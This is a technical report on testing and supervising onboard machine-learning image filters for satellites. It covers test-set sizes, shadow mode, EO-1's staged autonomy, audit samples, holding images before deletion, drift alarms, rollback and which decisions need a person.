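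For satellite images, the team should assign each whole scene to a single set, as Foulon and colleagues did with their wildfire images. This is still not strict enough if the training set includes an image of the same place from a week earlier, because the model may have learned what that harbour or salt flat looks like. A stricter test holds back whole regions and at least one season.

Aviation engineers face a similar problem with video. De Cacqueray and colleagues give a sample rule that each image may belong to only one dataset. But successive video frames are nearly identical, so a team would also have to assign each flight to only one dataset.

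ECSS also advises teams to use the test set only once. Suppose a team trains 14 versions of a filter, each of which wrongly deletes 1 percent of clear images, and tests each one on 299 clear images. Each version has about a 5 percent chance of making no mistakes on the test. If their mistakes are unrelated, there is a 51 percent chance that at least one version makes none, and the team may launch that one.

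### How many cases show an error rate below 1 percent

Suppose a filter wrongly rejects a share p of clear images. The chance that it handles one clear image correctly is 1 − p, and the chance that it handles n independent images correctly is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times:

chance of no errors = (1 − p)ⁿ

The team wants to rule out an error rate of 1 percent or more with 95 percent confidence. It therefore needs enough images that a filter with a 1 percent error rate would have at most a 5 percent chance of a perfect score:

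0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives:

n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 = −2.9957 ÷ −0.01005 = 298.07

Dividing by ln 0.99 reverses the inequality because ln 0.99 is negative. The team can't test a fraction of an image, so it rounds up to 299. A filter with an error rate above 1 percent would be even less likely to pass the test, so passing rules out those higher rates as well.

The 299 have to be clear images, since a cloudy image can't be wrongly rejected. If 40 percent of the images are clear, the team has to label about 750 to find them. Other limits need other numbers:

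| Errors seen | Limit to show | Independent cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 59 |
| 0 | 1% | 299 |
| 1 | 1% | 473 |
| 2 | 1% | 628 |
| 0 | 0.1% | 2,995 |

The team has to choose the size of the test in advance. If it plans to test 299 images, finds one error and then continues to 473, the filter gets a second chance to pass, so the team's confidence in the result is below 95 percent.

A test that allows no errors also fails many good filters. A filter that rejects 0.5 percent of clear images easily meets the requirement, but it has only a 22 percent chance of making no errors on 299 images. Teams that can get more labels should plan a larger test that allows a few errors.

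### Why 299 tiles from one scene do not count

The calculation multiplies the probabilities together, which is valid only if the results are independent. Tiles from one scene share the same light, weather, season and camera settings, and often the same kind of ground. If the filter mistakes fresh snow for cloud, it may fail on every tile of a snowy scene and succeed on every tile of a green one. The Maxar scenes in the ship study average 327 tiles, so a team could collect its 299 cases from one scene and learn almost nothing about how the filter performs elsewhere.

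Statisticians estimate the loss with a simple formula. If each scene supplies m tiles and the results within a scene have a correlation of ρ, then:

effective number of cases = total tiles ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

If 299 tiles come from one scene and have a correlation of 0.1, they are equivalent to about 10 independent cases (299 ÷ 30.8). A perfect score on 10 cases rules out only error rates above 26 percent. If the tiles always succeed or fail together, they count as a single case, and one success rules out only error rates above 95 percent.

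Ten tiles from each of 60 scenes would be worth about 316 cases at the same correlation, which is enough. However, the team can't estimate the correlation from a test with no errors, so it has to use results from earlier versions that did make mistakes. Testing one tile from each of 299 scenes is safer. Those scenes should be randomly selected from the conditions in which the satellite will work, because a test on one coast in June doesn't show how the model will perform over a desert in December.

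The result also applies only to the kind of image tested. A perfect score on simulated images limits the error rate for simulated images, but a model can still fail on images from a different camera, as the eight-band cloud networks did on Landsat 9.

### Difficult cases

An average score can hide a complete failure on a rare kind of scene. ECSS recommends selecting groups of important or difficult test images and scoring each group separately. For a cloud filter, the groups might be images of snow, sea ice, salt flats, sun glint on water, thin cloud and smoke.

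Each group needs its own images, so ten groups with a 1 percent limit need 2,990 independent clear scenes. A team that can't find that many may have to accept a looser limit for some groups, such as 5 percent, which needs 59 scenes per group. Among CloudScout's difficult images, the network wrongly rejected 2 of the 16 clear ones. With so few images, its true rate of wrong rejections on such ground could be as high as 34 percent. If a group is too small to test properly, the team can add it to the cage's map so that the satellite never deletes those images.

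The team should also test the filter on images from outside the planned conditions, such as night scenes or images taken with a dead detector. The filter doesn't have to classify these correctly, as long as the cage detects and keeps them.

For small networks, a mathematical proof might establish that no change of two brightness levels in any pixel can flip the answer for a given image. It doesn't establish that the answer is right, so the network could still label a clear image cloudy. GMV's *Software Product Assurance for Autonomous On-Board Software* (2023), a study for ESA, reports trials of tools for producing such proofs. Each tool suited only certain kinds of network, and none was mature enough for industrial use. GMV concluded that cages and similar protections were the suitable approach until the tools improve.

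### The quantized model on the target chip, then the flatsat

Compression or a change of chip can make the model that flies perform differently from the one the team trained. ECSS advises repeating the evaluation and tests after quantization or any other compression, first on the development computer and then on the real chip. Quantization lowered the ship detector's recall, and a change of chip lowered the precision of the OPS-SAT cloud network. If the threshold needs to change, the team should set it on validation images, because tuning it on the test set inflates the final score.

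ECSS also mentions programs that search for inputs on which the original and quantized networks disagree. They can find problems without labels, and a person only has to look at the images where the two outputs differ.

The last stage on the ground is the flatsat. The team plays raw images into it as if they came from the camera, and the complete software corrects, tiles, classifies and deletes them while other programs compete for memory and power. The team should also cut the power halfway through an image, fill the recorder, send a damaged model file and flip bits to see whether the cage and the fault checks respond. NAVI-Orbital was also tested on a flatsat before its first live captures. Air cools the hardware on a flatsat, so a separate test in a vacuum chamber is needed to find the kind of overheating that shut down the computer on the International Space Station.

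Recorded images are enough to test a filter, because its output doesn't change what the camera sees next. A model that aims the camera has to be tested in a simulator that produces the view from wherever the satellite has turned. Hobbs and colleagues propose such closed-loop tests in simulation, on the flight processor, with the real hardware, with robots that imitate the motion, and finally in flight. Their example is a learned controller that keeps a spacecraft pointing the right way. Researchers at the Technical University of Madrid have taken a similar controller for the satellite UPMSat-2 from simulation to a real-time embedded computer, according to the university's *Machine Learning Advances Safety-Critical Aerospace Systems*.

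Even after these tests, the team has no images from the new camera in orbit, so its limit on the error rate is provisional until people check the first ones.

### Models that accept any prompt

A team can collect test cases for a cloud filter because it has one task, but an operator can give a vision-language model a task that nobody considered during testing. A perfect score on 299 images with the prompt "Is there a ship in this image?" is not reliable evidence of how the model will answer "Is there an oil spill?", and the score may not hold even if the ship question is reworded.

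The ECSS handbook gives little guidance on vision-language models. It mentions generative AI only as a reason for future updates. It also warns that a network adapted from another task may keep unwanted abilities, and lists avoiding such adaptation as one remedy. A vision-language model is useful on a satellite because of abilities it gained in earlier training, so an operator who flies one can't follow that advice.

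Teams can test a fixed list of prompts and treat each one as separate software, with its exact wording under version control. Testing ten prompts on 299 independent cases each takes 2,990 runs. That is about 18 hours on a ground copy of the onboard computer, at the 22 seconds per frame that Huang and colleagues measured in orbit. Labelling the images would take far longer than running the model. Any new or reworded prompt would go through the same test before the satellite could act on it.

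A team could also draw 299 pairs of prompts and images at random from real requests. If the model answered them all correctly, the team could conclude with 95 percent confidence that it fails on fewer than 1 percent of such requests. This rate is an average, so one prompt could still fail every time. If operators used 200 prompts equally often and one never worked, the overall error rate would be only 0.5 percent. The result also wouldn't cover hostile prompts, because attackers don't choose prompts at random.

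For prompts outside the tested list, the operator can limit what the model's answers can trigger. The model may label images or suggest which to send first, but the satellite's software won't delete anything or turn the camera based on the model's answer. The software can also accept only a short list of replies, such as "yes", "no" and "unsure", and keep the image if the model returns anything else. Engineers can verify these limits completely for any prompt.

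## Checking onboard decisions in orbit

Once the camera is in orbit, people can compare the model's output with the camera's real images. The operator can then let the model do more as the evidence builds up.

### Five steps, from labels to new targets

A cautious operator starts with decisions that people can easily undo and leaves the permanent ones until last.

| The model may | Can people undo a mistake? | Evidence needed first | Who can overrule it |
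|---|---|---|---|
| Label images | Yes, the image arrives anyway | A clean run on the flatsat | Anyone who has the image |
| Reorder the queue | Yes, while the image is in storage | Recorded decisions that match people's judgement | The operator, by requesting an image |
| Compress some images harder | Only while the original is in storage | The same, plus proof that the compressed images are still useful | The operator, until the satellite deletes the original |
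| Discard images | Only during a delay before deletion | A low rate of wrong rejections in each landscape | The operator, during the delay |
| Choose the next target | No | Known precision and a tested manoeuvre | Onboard limits that people set beforehand |

An alert is as safe as a label if the full image is sent down later, because people can then check the model's decision. In *Demonstrating Onboard Inference for Earth Science Applications*, Zilberstein, Candela and colleagues (2025) planned for CogniSAT-6 to send a short summary through a relay satellite, then send down the complete image and the model's mask later for analysis. The check mattered because the team had trained its image models mainly on pictures from other satellites.

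Berg and colleagues propose that HYPSO-1 move rejected images to the back of the queue and send them when the link is free. They also want the satellite to send the label map for every image, because a rejected image may reveal a fault in the satellite itself, such as a pointing error. With 11 classes, a map of 598 by 1,092 pixels takes about 330 KB before compression. Reordering is reversible only if the link eventually has capacity for the delayed images. The satellite in the worked example takes 1,000 images a day and can send 74, so most low-priority images would be deleted to free space on the recorder before they could be sent.

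Compressing rejected images more heavily avoids that problem. Berg and colleagues list CHIME, a planned European hyperspectral mission, among those that aim to compress cloudy pixels more than the rest. In the worked example, the filter rejects 544 images a day. Compressing them 20-fold would reduce each to 65 MB and the total to 35 GB, more than a third of the 96 GB daily budget. If the model rejected a clear image by mistake, it would reach the ground in poor quality, but people would recognise the error.

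A satellite can discard cloudy images without a neural network. Thompson (2022), of JPL, describes an onboard test that marks a pixel as cloudy if it is brighter than a set threshold in each of three channels, with an adjustment for the height of the Sun. The satellite removes any segment with more than 25 percent cloud. Engineers can recalculate every step by hand, so errors are easy to trace, but the rule still needs testing over bright ground such as snow.

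Nobody on the ground can overrule a satellite that has 60 to 90 seconds to aim its camera, so people have to set the limits in advance. The manoeuvre also needs its own test, and *Flight of Dynamic Targeting on the CogniSAT-6 Spacecraft* (Chien, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team tried the turns on an identical spacecraft first. Outside researchers can check the choice of target afterwards if they have another view of the same place. *Evaluation of cloud coverage estimation within GOSAT-2/TANSO-FTS-2 FOV* (Hirose and Saitoh, 2026) assesses the camera that steers GOSAT-2's main instrument away from clouds. The paper's keywords include the imager on Himawari-8, a Japanese weather satellite, which suggests that the researchers used it as an independent reference.

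### Recording decisions without acting on them

In shadow mode, a satellite runs its model and records each decision but doesn't act on it. PhiSat-1 started this way after its launch on 2 September 2020. According to Intel, the satellite saved every image along with the network's cloud decision, so the ground team could check whether the network behaved as expected.

About three weeks later, the team announced that the network had worked in orbit. Neither Intel nor ESA's *Cloud mask from ɸ-sat-1* (2020) reports how many images the team checked or how many mistakes it found. Results from three weeks in September also can't show how well a cloud filter handles northern snow in January.

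Shadow mode uses up the downlink that the filter is supposed to save. Suppose the satellite in the worked example sends a random 74 of its 1,000 daily images, about 30 of them clear. To show that the filter rejects fewer than 1 percent of clear images, the team needs 299 clear images without a wrong rejection, which takes 11 days. With the filter switched on, 64 of the 74 daily images would have been clear, so the team receives about 380 fewer clear images over the 11 days. The 74 have to be random because the images an operator would normally send first may be easier to classify than the rest.

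Shadow mode is less informative for a model that aims the camera, because the satellite records where it would have pointed but doesn't take the picture. A wide forward view can partly replace the missing picture, as on CogniSAT-6.

For a few months in summer 2024, Berg and colleagues recorded the results of the classifier on HYPSO-1 and compared them with the images the satellite sent down. The classifier made too many errors, so they left the choice of images to the software on the ground.

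ESA says the PhiSat-2 team first verifies the cloud application on board in a fine-tuning phase, then runs it in normal operations. ESA doesn't say what score the application had to reach.

### How EO-1 gained authority

EO-1's move from recording onboard decisions to acting on them is the best documented. *Operational Lessons Learned from the Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment* (Sherwood, Chien and colleagues, 2005) and JPL's *Space Technology 6 Technology Validation Report* give the dates.

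| Date | What the satellite did |
|---|---|
| March 2003 | Ran the cloud detector |
| May 2003 | Ran the software that turns plans into commands |
| July 2003 | Carried out plans that the planner had made on the ground |
| January 2004 | Planned and took its own images |
| 17 March 2004 | Chose a follow-up image from its own analysis |
| 25 March 2004 | Decided which data to keep |
| January 2005 | Ran on the new software around the clock |

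Sherwood and colleagues put the first complete loop from analysis to follow-up image slightly later, in April 2004.

To test onboard deletion of cloudy images, JPL replaced the delete command with a dummy activity. The satellite still sent the images down, and its telemetry recorded which ones it would have deleted, so people could compare each decision with the picture.

JPL ran four kinds of test five times each: sending data down, taking an image, selecting data and choosing a follow-up. It declared the technology fully validated in May 2004. Five successes out of five rule out only failure rates above 45 percent. The data selection tests also counted as successes if the satellite kept or discarded images according to its classifier's result, so they could succeed even if the classifier was wrong.

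By August 2005 the satellite had planned about 2,700 more images, chosen about 300 more follow-ups and made 107 more decisions about which data to keep. JPL doesn't report how many of those 107 decisions were right.

EO-1 departed from the order in the first table by choosing its own follow-up images eight days before the first test of deletion. The risk was small because people had uploaded instructions for each possible follow-up image in advance, and the satellite only decided whether to take it. A satellite that picks any target within reach needs stronger evidence that its choices are reliable.

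The flight tests also revealed an error that the ground copy had missed because its cameras were simulated. The command to start recording reached EO-1's cameras several seconds late, which matters for an image that takes eight seconds. The team corrected this by sending the command earlier.

### Audit samples

Once a satellite starts deleting images, the ground receives only the ones that the filter approved, unless the satellite also sends down an audit sample. This is a random selection of the rejected images, which people check to see whether the filter was right.

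Suppose 5 percent of the 544 images that the filter drops each day are actually clear, or about 27 images. If people check 14 dropped images a day, they check 98 in a week. The chance that they find at least one error is:

1 − 0.95⁹⁸ = 0.993, or 99.3 percent

Showing that a filter works well takes longer than catching a bad one. Showing with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 1 percent of its drops are wrong requires 299 checks in a row without an error, which takes 22 days at 14 checks a day.

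The filter in the worked example would probably fail that test. It wrongly drops 4 clear images a day, which is 0.74 percent of its drops and within the limit, but 299 random checks have only an 11 percent chance of including none of those mistakes. The operator can accept a looser limit, such as 2 percent, which needs 149 clean checks, or 11 days, but the filter would still have only a one-in-three chance of passing. A filter needs an error rate far below the limit to pass this kind of test reliably.

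The audit measures wrong drops as a share of all drops, but the requirements in the previous section limit the share of clear images that the satellite loses. If 1 percent of the 544 drops are wrong, the satellite loses 5.4 clear images, or about 1.4 percent of the 400 taken that day. An operator who limits losses to 1 percent of clear images therefore has to show that fewer than 0.74 percent of drops are wrong.

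Auditing the filter by sending 14 full scenes a day would take 18 GB, or 19 percent of the daily downlink. That would leave 60 of the 74 daily places for images the filter approved, so the number of clear images would fall from 64 to 52. The operator would lose 12 clear images a day to the audit, compared with 4 to the filter.

Small previews solve most of this problem. A preview with a tenth of the width and height has a hundredth of the pixels, so it takes 13 MB instead of 1.3 GB. Fourteen previews take 0.2 percent of the daily downlink. The satellite could send previews of all 544 dropped images in about 7 GB, less than half the data in 14 full scenes. Joukhadar and colleagues report that a preview on SpIRIT took up about 500 KB, less than a tenth of a full image.

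A preview is good enough to judge whether cloud covers most of a scene, but not to find a 10 m boat that a ship detector missed. To check a ship detector, the satellite can send random tiles at full resolution. Fourteen tiles of the size in the ship study would take about 66 MB.

Random checks are slow to find mistakes in rare kinds of images. If 30 of the 544 images dropped each day show snow, a random daily sample of 14 will include a snowy image on only about 55 percent of days, and collecting 299 snowy images would take more than a year. If the operator reserves 4 of the 14 daily checks for snowy images, collecting them takes 75 days. To estimate the overall error rate from such a sample, the operator has to weight each group's error rate by the group's share of all dropped images.

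Missed events are even harder to find. Suppose a satellite sends 74 of its 1,000 images, and 4 of the 926 it holds back show a flood that the detector missed. Checking 14 random held-back images a day would find one of these floods about every 17 days. An operator can find missed floods sooner by checking more of the images that scored just below the detector's threshold, again weighting the results, and by comparing the alerts with flood reports from other sources.

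Intel's and ESA's announcements about PhiSat-1 describe the initial check but no audit afterwards, and Berg and colleagues only propose their queue for rejected images. Operators may run audits without publishing them. A customer who depends on an onboard filter should therefore ask how many rejected images people have checked and how many of those were clear.

### Holding images before deletion

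An audit can show that a filter is faulty, but it can't recover images the satellite has already deleted. If the satellite keeps rejected images for a few days, people can find the fault and still recover the clear ones. The table shows the chance that 14 checks a day reveal the fault in time if 5 percent of rejections are wrong, and the storage needed for 544 images a day.

| Days held | Checks | Chance of finding an error | Storage |
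|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 51% | 0.7 TB |
| 2 | 28 | 76% | 1.4 TB |
| 5 | 70 | 97% | 3.5 TB |
| 7 | 98 | 99.3% | 5.0 TB |

Delaying deletion for two days, as in the safety cage, is long enough to catch a filter that suddenly rejects everything, because people will notice within hours. Smaller faults need a delay of about five days, which takes 3.5 TB of storage, or about 1.7 TB with lossless compression. These times are slightly optimistic, since an audit image may wait three hours for a ground station pass, and someone then has to look at it and send a command to stop the deletions.

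Holding images also lets users object to the satellite's decision to drop them. If the satellite sends a preview of every dropped image at the next pass, a scientist who studies hurricanes can request a full image before the deadline. Each request takes 52 seconds of transmission, so an operator who expects many has to leave room for them in the daily budget.

### Drift alarms

Drift is a gradual change in the images or the model's results, for example because the camera ages or the season changes. A drift alarm compares simple statistics with their usual range and needs no labelled images. The satellite can report the average brightness of each band and the share of images the filter rejects, using only a few kilobytes a day.

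These alarms find large faults quickly but are poor at detecting small ones. Suppose the filter's wrong rejections rise from 4 to 27 a day, raising the total number of images it drops from 544 to 567. Even if the weather in each image were independent, the total would typically vary by about 16 from day to day. It varies more in practice because one storm can cover many images, so a rise of 23 would not stand out. The audit sample would almost certainly find this fault within a week.

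Weather records can make the alarm more sensitive. On SpIRIT, Joukhadar and colleagues compared the model's cloud probability for each image with the cloud cover that weather records gave for the same place and time:

conflict = | model's probability − recorded cloud share |

In the ten images where the model and the weather records disagreed most, the records showed 5 percent cloud on average, while the model gave a 71 percent probability of cloud. The team used the comparison to choose training images, but an operator could also track the average disagreement each day and raise an alarm when it grows. Sending the score, time and position at 50 bytes per image would take 50 KB for 1,000 images. Weather records are too coarse to show whether a particular image is clear, so the alarm can only point people to images that need checking.

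### Returning to an earlier model

Rollback means replacing a faulty model with the previous version. It works best if the old version is still on board, because the operator then only has to send a short command. EO-1's uplink, for example, ran at 2 kbit/s, and Sherwood and colleagues calculated that the complete autonomy software would have taken more than a week to upload without compression. At that speed, even CloudScout's 2.1 MB model would take 14 ten-minute contacts, or almost two days.

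During the early tests, JPL uploaded the new software several days ahead, ran it, and then reset the processor, which restarted with the original flight software. This returned the satellite to a known state after every test, successful or not.

When rolling back to an earlier model, an operator has to restore its threshold and input scaling along with its weights, because an old network with the new version's scaling could give meaningless results. It is safer to store all these parts as one package with a version number. Rollback also has to trigger a search through the images on hold, because the faulty version may have rejected clear ones.

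### Checking again after each update

EO-1's software had about 25 faults in roughly its first 22 months, and four of them caused the mission to lose images. JPL found that faults were generally more common after a new release. The most common type was a mistake in the software's description of the spacecraft, and the ground tests had missed many of these. A model that is allowed to delete images should therefore go back to shadow mode when its operator changes it.

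The old version can keep making the decisions while the satellite runs both versions on the same images and records where they disagree. If they disagree on 30 of 1,000 images, people only need to look at those 30 to see which version makes fewer mistakes, because the two share any errors on the rest. Previews of those 30 images would take about 390 MB. This comparison doesn't give either version's total error rate, so the operator still needs the audit sample.

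Joukhadar and colleagues tested SpIRIT's retrained cloud detector on 20 images in what they called a "same-image audit". They had planned to use 118, but the satellite failed first. Clear images matter most when testing a filter that deletes cloudy ones, and only three of the 20 were clear. The detector classified two correctly but gave the third a cloud probability of almost exactly 1. One mistake in three is consistent with a true error rate anywhere from 1 to 91 percent, so the test gave almost no evidence about whether the satellite could safely delete images.

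### Where a person must decide

Companies that sell onboard AI argued in 2026 about which decisions still need a person. In *AI just reached production in European space*, a trade publication's report on the SmallSat Europe conference, David (2026) concludes from one panel that the speakers based this on how much time there is to decide. They assumed that missile interception, which allows less than a second, has to be automatic, and they wanted people to keep decisions that could cause irreversible harm to civilians. None claimed to have settled the cases in between, which take minutes to hours and include choosing what a satellite should photograph.

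Guy de Carufel, who runs the satellite-scheduling company Cognitive Space, said Europe would need more automation but warned of "a huge risk". He said users can't fully trust large language models, and that the answers need guardrails and verification. Stewart Hall, of the space company Telespazio, said European militaries would not accept decisions made by opaque code. Hall said the law requires a record that lets reviewers trace each decision to an accountable person, even if the model is accurate.

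Viney Dhiri of D-Orbit UK made the commercial case for deletion: "take the data, extract the intelligence, delete it". Dhiri added that somebody else could store the data. If nobody does, a reviewer investigating a missed ship six months later can read what the model reported but can't check it against the image. Deleting images is compatible with checking decisions later only if the satellite keeps some evidence, such as a preview, the score, the threshold and the model version, along with a record of who approved that version to delete images. Apart from the preview, all of this fits into a few hundred bytes per image.

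David quotes company executives but nobody from a space agency or a defence ministry, so Hall's account of what militaries require is second-hand. The space agencies' position is clearer from their actions. JPL let EO-1 take only follow-up images for which people had uploaded instructions, and ESA chose to give PhiSat-2's users the images as well as the results. The ECSS handbook accepts a human procedure as one protection against model failure, but it doesn't list decisions that always need a person.

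The time available is, on its own, a poor guide to which onboard decisions a person should check. A satellite has about a minute to aim at a gap in the clouds, which is too short for a person to check the choice, but a mistake loses only one picture. Deleting an image is rarely urgent, so a person could approve it days later. Alerts also usually leave time for a person to review them. A coastguard officer who receives a ship alert ten minutes after the satellite took the picture can still decide whether to send a boat, and can ask for the picture first if the satellite has kept it.
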